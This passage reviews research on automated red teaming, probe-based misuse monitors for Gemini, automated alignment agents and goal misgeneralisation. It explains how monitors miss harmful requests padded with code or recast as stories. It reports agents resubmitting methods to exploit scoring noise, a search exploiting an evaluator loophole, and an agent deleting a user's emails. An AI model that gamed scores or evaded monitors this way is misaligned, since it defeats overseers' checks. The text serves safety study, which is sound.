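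Unlike the 2024 hardening experiment, Meta's method added borderline prompts, which are harmless requests that look like harmful ones, to teach the model when not to refuse. Meta tracked both false refusals and unsafe answers, and found that the quality of the safety data mattered more than the quantity.

### Diversity loss in adaptive testing

Another approach alternates between training an attacker and training the model it attacks, so that each has to adapt to the other. This resembles unsupervised environment design, with the attacker as the environment generator. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, used GRPO to train both models.

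In conversations of up to five turns, a 14-billion-parameter attacker got harmful answers from GPT-4.1 on about 90% of test objectives. Separately, training a 7-billion-parameter defender against a similar attacker in single-turn exchanges reduced attack success on the HarmBench test from 18.8% to 4.7% and barely changed the defender's MMLU score. But the defender's compliance with harmless requests that looked suspicious also fell, from 99.2% to 88.8% on one test and from 95.6% to 93.6% on another.

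The attacker, however, settled on a few ways of framing its requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect this is why the defender remained weaker against unfamiliar attacks. The success rate of one collection of these attacks fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%, while another training method brought it down to 10.3%. They tried two remedies that keep the attacker's choice of words more random. One made the attacks slightly more varied but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. More varied wording doesn't guarantee more varied strategies, because an attacker can phrase the same trick in many ways.

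Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the narrowing with a different defender. Tava measured variety as the average distance in meaning between attacks on the same objective, divided by its value before training. After 24 attacker updates, this measure had fallen from 1 to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in three runs, a loss of 37–39%. Over the same period, the share of objectives on which the first attack succeeded rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the narrowing.

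Part of the loss may be due to longer attacks, which tend to score as more alike. Comparing attacks of similar length gave values of about 0.7. Tava also ended training after seeing intermediate results, which makes the statistical intervals somewhat optimistic.

A follow-up looked for the cause. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compared normal training with two variations:

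| Training | Diversity after 12 updates | Diversity after 24 updates | Share of attacks that succeed after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and defender both learn | 0.89 | 0.55 | 84% |
| Defender stays fixed | 0.50 | 0.52 | 67% |
| Both learn, attacker at half the learning rate | 1.00 | 0.71 | 53% |

The attacks became less varied even when the defender never changed, so the defender's learning can't be the only cause. The more likely cause is the reward, which was 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one, with no bonus for novelty. From the first update, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general. During the first half of training, an attack succeeded 13–14 percentage points more often if the most similar attack from the previous round had succeeded. Training makes the attacker more likely to generate attacks like the ones that succeeded, so the attacks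 become a little less varied each round.

Slower learning mostly delayed the problem, although it looks like a remedy in the table. At success rates of 40–60%, the slow attacker was less varied than the normally trained one. Each kind of attacker had only one run, and the first two runs had diverged before their training differed, so the exact gaps mean little. Tava also didn't change the reward, which would be the direct test.

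An obvious countermeasure is an archive that keeps a place for every category. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose a similar idea, an extra reward for strategies unlike earlier ones, but haven't tested it. In Kwon's experiments, adding a novelty reward to a PPO attacker raised the number of distinct attacks it found from three to four but lowered its success rate from 92% to 37%. S-GFN found 134 distinct attacks with a 93% success rate. The need for diversity is well established, but quality-diversity search isn't the only way to get it and may not be the best.

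### Auditing models with tasks they set themselves

Red teaming looks for failures of a known type. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, use open-ended search for a broader audit, to find out what a model can and can't do. One model, the scientist, invents tasks for another, the subject, which can be a copy of itself:

1. The scientist sees a random sample of tasks from the archive and proposes a new family of tasks, written as code with instructions and a scoring rule.
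2. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is interestingly new.
3. The subject attempts the task several times, and either a program or a language model marks the answers.
4. The task joins the archive, as a capability if the subject consistently succeeds or as a failure if it consistently fails.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at about 10 cents each. GPT-4o failed at some surprisingly easy ones, such as doing three arithmetic operations in sequence or continuing a simple symbol pattern, but it solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that Lu and colleagues couldn't find online. About 20% of proposals still counted as new at the end, so the search hadn't run out of new tasks.

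An audit's findings depend a good deal on the scientist, the model that sets the tasks. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the tasks for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 in 46 groups, many of them more abstract and creative. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists for this reason. Their main experiments vary the models but not the search, so they don't show how much the archive adds over simply asking a model for thousands of test questions.

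Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the GPT-4o tasks clear and valid. The automatic marker agreed with human judgements with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines the share of answers marked correct that really were correct with the share of correct answers that the marker recognised. The marker was slightly too lenient, and it agreed less with people on tasks they rated very difficult.

An F1 of 0.86 is less impressive than it sounds if most of the answers were correct. If three quarters were, a marker that passed every answer would have a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 2 × 0.75 × 1 / (0.75 + 1), or 0.86, without detecting a single failure. The real marker did better, since it identified genuine failures, but safety auditors also need to know how many it missed. Lower agreement on the hardest tasks is a particular problem because those tasks matter most when a new model may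 have unexpected abilities.

GPT-4o was a frontier model at the time, so this is evidence of the second grade. But it is mainly about finding unexpected strengths and weaknesses, and most of the reported examples are puzzles, instructions and creative exercises. Lu and colleagues suggest that the system could reveal a new way around a model's safeguards before release, but they don't report finding one. They also suggest that models could train on the tasks it discovers, which would make it a way to improve capabilities too.

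## Searching automatically for better misuse detectors

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't stop every attack, so developers also monitor what users ask. Google DeepMind has used AlphaEvolve, the evolutionary search that sped up Gemini's training, to design such a monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares the evolved monitor with ones that people designed. Few studies show a company using the same search system for both efficiency and safety.

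### How a probe reads a prompt

The monitors are meant to detect prompts in which users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to identify because a developer trying to fix a vulnerability asks many of the same questions as someone trying to exploit it.

One option is to have a second language model judge whether each prompt is harmful. If the second model is about as capable as the first, this can double the cost of the service. A probe is far cheaper. As Gemini processes a prompt, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe is a small classifier that uses the activations at one layer, about halfway through the model, to score the prompt. If the score passes a threshold, the system can intervene. Gemini computes the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's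 own arithmetic. Kramár and colleagues estimate that this costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model.

The two kinds of monitor can also be combined. When a probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pair cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and had a lower error, though the error bars are wide.

### Why long inputs defeat simple probes

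The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores. An attention probe takes a weighted average and learns how much weight to give each token. A third design, which Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax, uses only the highest-scoring token (or several, if it has several sets of scores).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a harmful request is 50 tokens long. Each of its tokens scores +10, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt whose total score is above zero. The attention probe gives each token of the request 1,000 times the weight of every other token.

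| Probe | Request in a 100-token prompt | Request in a million-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.5 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 10.0 | −0.5 |
| Highest token | 10 | 10 |

In a long prompt, the many ordinary tokens outweigh a harmful request, even for the attention probe. Kramár and colleagues tested this by placing harmful requests before, after or between large amounts of code. The averaging probe missed 99% of these attacks and the attention probe missed 88%.

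Using the highest token score has the opposite problem, because longer prompts have more chances to cause a false alarm. If one ordinary token in a million gets a high score by accident, a harmless 100-token prompt triggers the probe 0.01% of the time and a harmless million-token prompt does so 63% of the time. One MultiMax probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

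The best hand-made designs compromise between the two. They compute an attention-weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and take the highest of these averages, so a harmful request stands out however much code surrounds it. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also works, but a single prompt can be a million tokens long, and its activations don't fit in the chips' memory. Using long prompts made training 22 times as expensive.

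### The AlphaEvolve run

AlphaEvolve started with a basic attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs in one large run. The evaluator trained each design on short prompts, then measured its errors on a separate set that included some long ones. Because the researchers had saved Gemini's activations to disk, they could test a new design without running Gemini again.

The search tried to lower the largest of several weighted error rates. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 200 and missed attacks a weight of 4, so flagging 1% of ordinary prompts counted as much as missing half of the attacks. False alarms were weighted more heavily because attacks are very rare in real traffic, and even a low false alarm rate would affect many innocent users.

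Early in the run, AlphaEvolve found a version of MultiMax that also learns how much weight to give each set of scores. The researchers had already developed MultiMax, so this was largely a rediscovery. The more complicated final design uses the lowest-scoring tokens as well as the highest, adds gates that can turn scores up or down, and penalises some kinds of complexity during training.

Late in the run, comments about obscure ideas such as "Holographic Attention" also appeared in the programs. Kramár and colleagues attribute these comments to one of their prompts, which asked the model for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of.

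### The evolved probe against hand-made ones

For the final comparison, Kramár and colleagues retrained the evolved design on the same data as the others and used a different weighting. The published results fit the formula

test error = (50a + 5m + 2h) / 57,

where a is the average false alarm rate on ordinary prompts, m is the average share of attacks missed, and h is the average false alarm rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. A test error of 2.5% therefore doesn't mean that the probe misjudges 2.5% of prompts. The evolved probe has about that score and misses 17% of attacks, averaged over the five attack tests.

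| Detector | Test error | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic attention probe (the seed) | 3.53% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 2.53% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 11.3% |
| Ten-token averages (the selected hand-made probe) | 2.64% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| The same, but using the highest token after training | 2.50% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 3.6% |
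| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor | 2.04% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% |

AlphaEvolve clearly improved on its seed probe. By the formula, catching the long attacks lowered the test error by about 1.5 points, while extra false alarms on long harmless prompts raised it by about 0.75. The probe reads Gemini's activations without changing the model, so general capability can't explain the improvement, though it can explain improvements in many safety scores.

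The evolved probe performed about as well as the hand-made designs. Because each design's result depends partly on the random numbers that start its training, Kramár and colleagues trained 100 copies of each design and kept the one that did best on validation data. They then estimated how often one design would beat another if they repeated this procedure. The selected hand-made probe beat AlphaEvolve's in 51% of the simulated repeats, while AlphaEvolve's beat the design it evolved from in more than 96%.

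Even the improvement over the seed depends on the weight given to missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues had earlier used a weight of 1 instead of 5. With a weight of 1, the seed's error is 0.94%, the evolved probe's is 0.96% and the selected hand-made probe's is 0.88%. The seed's error is slightly lower than the evolved probe's even though the seed misses 92% of long attacks, which is a good reason to prefer the weight of 5. On a dozen public datasets about topics such as ethics and news, with a different language model, the evolved probe again tied with a plain attention probe, so its advantage seems to be specific to long inputs.

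The search may also have had an unfair advantage. Its evaluator used long prompts to score designs, but the data used to choose among the 100 copies and set the thresholds contained none. Kramár and colleagues cite the good results on public datasets as a sign that this did not distort the comparison much, but those results can't show whether the search tailored its design to the long prompts.

AlphaEvolve therefore added almost nothing to the quality of these detectors, because people had designs that were just as good. The result for Gemini's training kernel was stronger, since the evolved rule beat the experts' rule. The search may still have saved labour, but the paper doesn't report how many hours either approach took. Nobody asked the same model for 2,500 independent designs either, so we don't know whether evolution contributed even to the improvement on the seed.

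### What Google deployed

Google now uses probes to detect cyber misuse in publicly available versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings "directly informed" this deployment, but they don't say which design is in production. The probe they selected for further experiments was designed by hand.

Probes as a safety method therefore have the top grade of evidence, while the evolved probe has roughly the second. The evolved probe worked on a production model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but that was a fast, cheap model and not Google's most capable.

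Neither kind of probe makes Gemini secure. The detectors in the comparison missed between 4% and 51% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, and the one that missed 4% also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Noise, loopholes and labour

Much of the apparent progress early in the run was probably luck, since the search kept whichever probes happened to score well. The search cut the seed's test error by about half when measured during the run, but by only 28% in the final comparison. Training several copies of each design during the search reduced the noise but took more computing.

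The search also satisfied its metrics in unintended ways. Kramár and colleagues had AlphaEvolve improve the instructions for a model that writes attacks on Gemini. Early runs produced attacks so long that they crashed the servers, because the evaluator counted a missing response as a success. Counting it as a failure solved the problem, but the researchers say that surprises like this were common.

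With the loophole closed, evolved instructions raised the share of attacks that succeeded on the first try from 20% to 26%. This is a useful gain for testing defences, although the paper doesn't compare it with the gain from the same effort by a person. A more elaborate attacker, which got ten turns and could learn from its failures, did worse than repeating the first turn ten times. Simple baselines did similarly well in Gideoni and colleagues' work on code search.

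Building a sound evaluator took a lot of human work. Researchers usually ran a small search, checked the results against measures that AlphaEvolve was not optimising, found out why those measures lagged, fixed the evaluator and ran a larger search. The larger search often exposed new computing bottlenecks. Any estimate of the labour that AlphaEvolve saves has to subtract this work.

### Later safety uses of evolutionary search

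In its May 2026 account of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind lists "critical safety mitigations for frontier AI models" among the system's uses, but doesn't describe the mitigations or give any figures. The acknowledgements name Kramár, Arthur Conmy and Rohin Shah, who all co-wrote the probe paper, so the phrase may refer to the same probes and isn't evidence of a further success.

The closest later experiment with a measured result concerns hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2026) used a language model to evolve programs that estimate how uncertain another model is about a claim. The evolved detectors beat strong hand-made ones by a statistically significant margin on six of nine datasets, though the search trained on only one. They did better against human designs than AlphaEvolve's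 probe did. But a hallucination detector mainly makes a model more reliable, and unlike a misuse detector, it doesn't face an opponent trying to fool it.

Researchers have also evolved parts of the training process, including training objectives such as DiscoPOP, a formula for teaching models human preferences. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys many such projects. One, EVOREFUSE, evolves harmless instructions that look malicious, then uses them to train models not to refuse unnecessarily. In most of the defences the survey covers, evolution tunes the choices around a conventional method and doesn't replace it. Dong and colleagues warn that studies of attacks often change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what evolution contributed.

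### Research agents with a leaderboard

The largest measured results from automated search on safety problems come from a different kind of system. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known faults to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel:

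1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far.
2. It proposes a training method and writes the code.
3. A monitor checks that the method doesn't use test data or copy a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate evaluator scores the result on several safety tests and rejects methods that damage general capability.
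6. The score and the code go on a shared forum, where the other agents can build on them.

For every fault, the top method also improved results on a safety test that the agents had never seen. On seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best idea from a group of 28 experienced researchers. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

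In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The search had optimised for this audit, so the gap on other safety problems could be much larger. The result is still second-grade evidence that automated search can make a frontier model safer.

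Open-ended methods account for little of this success. The agents share results through a forum that works much like an archive of programs, and removing it cut the improvement on sycophancy from 23.3% to 17.1% of what was possible, though each figure comes from a single run. But nothing in the standard system rewards variety. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods took the same basic approach, and across the ten faults, broader exploration wasn't associated with higher scores. When Chen and colleagues accepted only novel methods, the winning method did much better on the audit for power seeking but worse on the one for sycophancy.

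These agents also tried to exploit noise in the scoring. A second monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance.

### Which safety problems suit automated search

Kramár and colleagues recommend automated search for safety problems that researchers can reduce to one or a few numbers. Misuse detection fits well because experts can label examples in advance and a computer can train and score a probe quickly. Speed matters because it determines how many methods an agent can try. At 30 minutes of training per method, an agent could make at most 96 attempts in the 48 hours that Chen and colleagues allowed. If a fault appeared only after the model under test had worked for two days, the agent would have time for only one attempt.

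Some of the most serious safety questions cannot be answered by direct measurement. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider how developers could estimate the probability that a new AI system is secretly scheming against them. Automated researchers would have to work on measurable substitutes. The paper argues that the agents' mistakes would be harder to identify than human ones, and more likely to be shared, because the agents have the same weights and similar training. Developers could then conclude that a dangerous system was safe even if none of the agents had tried to deceive them.

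## Environment design against wrongly learned goals

Refusal training and misuse detectors protect against people who ask a model for something harmful. A model can also do harm without such a request if it has learned the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an agent trained to collect a coin in game levels where the coin was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

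Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. Google DeepMind (2022) emphasised that this can happen even when the reward is correct. The coin agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, but in training it earned exactly the same reward by going to the coin's usual place.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) separates goal misgeneralisation from incompetence because the remedies differ. An agent that understands its environment better is usually more competent, but if its goal is wrong, it may pursue that goal more effectively. Open-ended training aims to produce agents that handle unfamiliar situations, so it could make a wrong goal more dangerous unless the choice of tasks also corrects the goal.

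### Why average reward barely punishes a wrong goal

Suppose an agent earns 1 for completing a task as intended and 0 otherwise, and a wrong goal calls for different behaviour in only 1 training task in 1,000. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly averages 0.999, while an ideal agent averages 1. Training never finds the exact optimum, and a difference of 0.001 can easily be smaller than the noise. If the two goals usually call for different behaviour after deployment, the same agent will fail most of the time.

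An agent that has learned the wrong goal has a regret (the best achievable score minus its own) of 0 on 999 of these tasks and 1 on the other. A generator that maximizes regret will therefore keep proposing the rare task. Once that task makes up half of training, the agent's average regret rises from 0.001 to 0.5 per task, a 500-fold increase. When the agent learns the intended goal, its regret on the rare task falls to zero and the generator switches to other tasks. The developers don't have to know in advance what the wrong goal is.

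### What the theory guarantees

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) turned this argument into two theorems. A task is "distinguishing" if some way of pursuing the wrong goal perfectly does badly on the intended one. All scores are between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of training tasks that are distinguishing, and let ε be how far short of the best possible result training may stop.

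The first theorem concerns training on average reward. If α is no larger than ε, some agent comes within ε of the best average score in training and still pursues the wrong goal perfectly after deployment. If a share β of deployment tasks are distinguishing, and pursuing the wrong goal can lower the score by more than C on each, this agent loses more than βC on average. The second theorem concerns minimax regret training, which minimizes the agent's largest regret on any task. Every agent within ε of that minimum scores within ε of the best possible on any mixture of tasks the generator can produce.

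With α = 0.001, ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.9, training on average reward can produce an agent that loses more than 0.9 after deployment, while training on minimax regret limits the loss to at most 0.01.

The proof for minimax regret starts with an agent that can see the whole task. Such an agent could in principle act optimally every time, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. An agent whose maximum regret is within ε of zero has regret of at most ε on every task, and therefore on average over any mixture of tasks. The converse also holds, so an agent that is safe in this sense under every mixture must be close to minimax regret, however its developers trained it.

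The first theorem shows only that a wrong goal can survive, because it doesn't model which goals a neural network learns most easily. Brown and Young studied that question in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using over 100 training sequences in small mazes. Their agents generalised more from an object's shape than from its colour, and preferences from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal. Developers train language models in several stages, so environment design late in training might have to remove a wrong goal the model has already learned, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't test.

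The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't see everything relevant. Suppose two mazes look identical, but the reward is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the agent gets one try. It can only guess, so its regret is 0.5 in each. The generator can then keep proposing these two mazes and ignore a third in which pursuing a wrong goal gives a regret of 0.4. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how training can stagnate this way, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that refining the objective along the same lines could address it.

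### The grid-world experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated mouse in mazes of 13 by 13 squares. In each of three games, a wrong goal coincided with the intended one in most training mazes. They compared three ways of choosing the mazes:

- Domain randomisation draws them at random from a fixed mixture, which is ordinary training on average reward.
- Robust prioritised level replay, a version of the method used for AdA, trains the agent only on mazes from its archive, which holds 4,096.
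- ACCEL does the same, but also makes random edits to archived mazes, such as adding a wall, and keeps the results with high regret.

The two regret-based methods were each run with two measures of regret. The practical measure is the agent's highest score so far in a maze minus its current average score there. The exact measure uses the best possible score instead, which a route-finding algorithm can compute only because the games are so simple.

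The share of distinguishing mazes in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% included for comparison. Nearly all the test mazes were distinguishing.

| Game | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Share that random training needed | Result with regret-based training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | About 10% | All versions worked at 1%, some at lower shares |
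| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% | Worked at lower shares than random training |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | About 10% | ACCEL did best with exact regret, but worse than random training with estimated regret |

ACCEL with exact regret remained robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels. At the lowest share, a run in either cheese game would draw roughly 1.6 million new mazes, of which only about 16 would be distinguishing. ACCEL can keep those few and fill its archive with variations on them. Replay with the practical estimate of regret was the least robust of the regret-based versions overall. Even the better agents handled some cases badly, such as particular cheese positions.

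Greater skill doesn't explain the improvement, because agents trained with every method did well on ordinary mazes, and those that failed the test still went efficiently to the corner or the dish. The test therefore separates safety from capability more cleanly than most safety benchmarks do.

Regret-based training took nearly twice as long on the same hardware, because measuring regret requires extra attempts. But when Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran random training for 1.5 billion steps on the dish game, it still did worse than most of the regret-based versions did with the usual 200 million.

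Adding suitable training examples by hand is a stronger baseline. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which first demonstrated the problem experimentally, found that more varied training could alleviate it. In the coin game, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough. Developers who can predict which wrong goal an agent might learn may therefore not need a regret-seeking generator. The generator's added benefit comes from the cases they fail to anticipate.

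The size of the advantage also depends on how the games are designed. In the dish game, the agent's input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, to encourage the wrong goal. When the input encoded each position once, every method, including random training, was fairly robust.

These results have only the third grade of evidence, but they clearly build on open-endedness research. The methods come from unsupervised environment design, and Michael Dennis, who helped introduce it, co-wrote the paper.

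### When the regret estimate is wrong

The failure in keys and chests came from how regret was estimated in practice. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible. The mazes that could distinguish the right goal from the wrong one had 10 keys and 3 chests, and an agent that had learned to collect every key wasted time on surplus keys. With so few chests, it seldom achieved a high score by chance. If an agent's best score in a maze is no higher than its average, the estimated regret is zero, even when a good agent would score much higher.

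ACCEL's ability to edit mazes then became a disadvantage, because it optimised for misleading estimates more effectively than simple replay did. Samvelyan notes that poor estimates can also lead a generator to favour tasks where the agent does badly because of randomness. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, confirm that existing estimates miss challenging levels. They propose an estimate that works better, especially in larger environments, but they aim to improve general performance rather than correct wrong goals.

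Choosing tasks by learnability has a similar weakness. If an agent with the wrong goal always fails the rare task, its success rate on that task is zero, so the task's learnability is also zero. The filters that developers use for reasoning models would then discard the task that exposes the wrong goal.

Looking only for mazes where the agent scores low doesn't work either. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the corner game, unsolvable mazes typically made up about 80% of the archive, and the agents didn't learn to handle even ordinary mazes.

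### Tasks out of range and rewards that are wrong

The guarantee covers only tasks that the generator can produce. When the training mixture contained no distinguishing mazes, replay could not find any, and the standard version of ACCEL could not create them. A version that could move the cheese anywhere succeeded, but the people who wrote its editing rules knew that the cheese's position mattered. Developers of a real system would need a generator broad enough to vary features that nobody suspected would matter.

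The range of training tasks doesn't always have to cover every deployment task. In one experiment, the training mazes that distinguished finding the cheese from going to the corner had the cheese only in a limited area around that corner. Some of the agents trained with regret-based methods still learned to find the cheese anywhere in the maze, while agents trained on random mazes failed however large the area was.

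An incorrect reward is a more serious problem, because selecting for maximum regret amplifies errors as readily as useful lessons. Suppose developers want a model to answer honestly, but its graders hold a false belief about 1 question in 1,000. On that question, a model that repeats the false belief scores 1 and an honest model scores 0. The honest model's measured regret is therefore 1, so a generator that maximizes regret will keep selecting that question until training has removed the honest answer.

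Keeping questions that graders misjudge out of training doesn't solve the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a model may learn to simulate its evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation in training was correct. Both goals earn the same reward when graders are right, and graders' mistakes make the reward favour simulating them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable on tasks that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, but acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong on exactly those tasks. Their method therefore suits goals that developers can score correctly but rarely think to test.

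### The missing test on language models

No published work from 2026 appears to have used minimax regret to correct wrong goals in language models. The closest method, from *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), uses regret to improve capability. One model writes small programs that serve as training environments, writes a hint for each, and then tries to solve them. The estimated regret is the model's average score with the hint minus its average score without it.

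SPADE raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average on eight reasoning and programming benchmarks from 50.2 to 58.3. The best fixed set of environments raised it to 53.0, and a different reward for the environment designer raised it to 55.9. The difference between the two rewards can't be attributed to regret alone, because SPADE's reward gives regret a weight of 0.4 and gives a weight of 0.6 to keeping the model's success rate near 40–60%.

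SPADE in its present form would be a poor safeguard against wrong goals. The same model plays with and without the hint, so if it pursues the wrong goal both times, the estimated regret is zero. Its target success rate also favours moderately difficult tasks over ones the model always fails. And since the model writes the scoring code, a misunderstanding of the intended goal could end up in the reward.

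*SIGMA* (2026) is closer in purpose. It generates scenarios for alignment training, including some in which a model must choose between behaving as intended and serving or protecting a goal of its own. These are distinguishing tasks, though the paper doesn't use that term. It uses a grid of 12 subject areas and three kinds of threat to guide coverage, so people have to specify the kinds of failure to look for, whereas a regret-seeking generator might find one that nobody had listed.

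In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) start from the same problem with average scores: a self-driving system can improve its average by imitating routine driving more closely while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards. They propose many separate requirements, each with its own test situations and pass mark, so that better routine driving can't compensate for failing the hazard test. But their main objective is the share of requirements that a system violates, which is still an average. If only 1 requirement in 1,000 exposes a wrong goal, violating it still adds only 0.001 to the objective.

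## Whether the safety uses justify the research

Red-teaming archives, evolved detectors and regret-seeking task generators all come from a field that mainly aims to make AI more capable. Some of its leading researchers cite these safety uses as a reason to continue the research. Several have also written about the dangers, so much of the debate is among the field's own researchers.

### Positions within the field

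Hughes and colleagues claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended, and that research on open-ended systems will be essential for deploying increasingly general and autonomous AI safely. The first claim is close to true by definition, since a system that outdoes people at a wide range of tasks should be able to keep discovering things they don't know. But it describes the finished system and leaves open which methods will produce it. They list reinforcement learning, self-improvement, task generation and evolutionary algorithms as possible paths. If reinforcement learning produces superhuman AI without an archive or an evolutionary loop, quality-diversity research won't have been essential, even though the resulting system is open-ended.

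Hughes and colleagues base their safety claim on learnability. Once people can't follow what a system produces, it stops being open-ended for them, so it has to stay understandable to succeed as well as to be safe. They also write that nobody should be striving to build a powerful open-ended system that still has the safety problems they list. But understanding what a system produces is not enough to prevent harm. A clear recipe for a new toxin is both novel and learnable, and they treat such dangers as a separate problem.

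*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) explains why an open-ended search is hard to control. Its designer has an ideal objective, such as AI that is useful and harmless, but explicit incentives drive the search and may encourage that objective only indirectly. The agents it produces can also develop incentives of their own. Evolution, for example, rewarded survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who use birth control and care about justice. Ecoffet and colleagues find this worrying but also encouraging, because much of what people value came from escaping evolution's incentives.

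Ecoffet and colleagues call the underlying problem a tension between creativity and control, and their evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia devastated wildlife and failed to solve the problem they were brought in for. They make few confident recommendations and propose experiments instead. In one, MAP-Elites would have to find good solutions for a list of wanted cells without ever finding one for a list of forbidden cells. This would measure how much a given amount of control reduces creativity.

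*Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that safety must come before the deployment of open-ended agents. A safety test can cover only what a system has produced so far. If the system keeps producing new things, later ones may exceed the acceptable risk even though earlier ones passed. Any safety certificate can therefore expire, which is a good argument for continuous testing. The paper also proposes a trilemma in which improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily worsens the third. It offers no derivation or measurement to support this, and a better monitor could presumably improve safety without reducing speed or novelty.

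The paper's real-world examples involve ordinary agents. One agent, built with the software OpenClaw, deleted a user's emails after its memory management discarded an instruction to ask first. The incident is a fair warning about long-running agents, but it provides little evidence about open-ended search in particular.

Sheth and colleagues are also unclear about how much they want to restrict. Their title concerns deployment, their position statement asks developers to address the risks "before further development", and they later deny wanting to constrain development broadly. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *What If AI Never Stops Learning?* (2026), a summary from one author's institute, calls for safety research to advance alongside capabilities, which is nearly what Hughes and colleagues recommend. Sheth and colleagues accept that red teaming is an important argument for open-ended methods,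 but reply that the same mechanisms can cause failures nobody has tested for.

### The case from Recursive

Jeff Clune, a co-author of the 2020 paper, has since co-founded Recursive Superintelligence. The company launched in May 2026 at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to a press release from Amazon, which supplies its computing. Recursive says the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms. On its website, the company promises to prioritise safety but doesn't say how much money, staff or computing it will commit to it.

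In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune gives three reasons. He thinks the benefits, such as curing diseases, outweigh the risks. He believes humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should help build it. He also argues that open-ended algorithms can make AI safer, citing Rainbow Teaming and Automated Capability Discovery as methods that find failures in frontier models and so can help developers patch them automatically.

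The published evidence is stronger for finding failures than for fixing them. Both methods found failures in GPT-4o, but the hardening experiment used a small model, and Meta hasn't reported how much Rainbow Teaming helped Llama 3.

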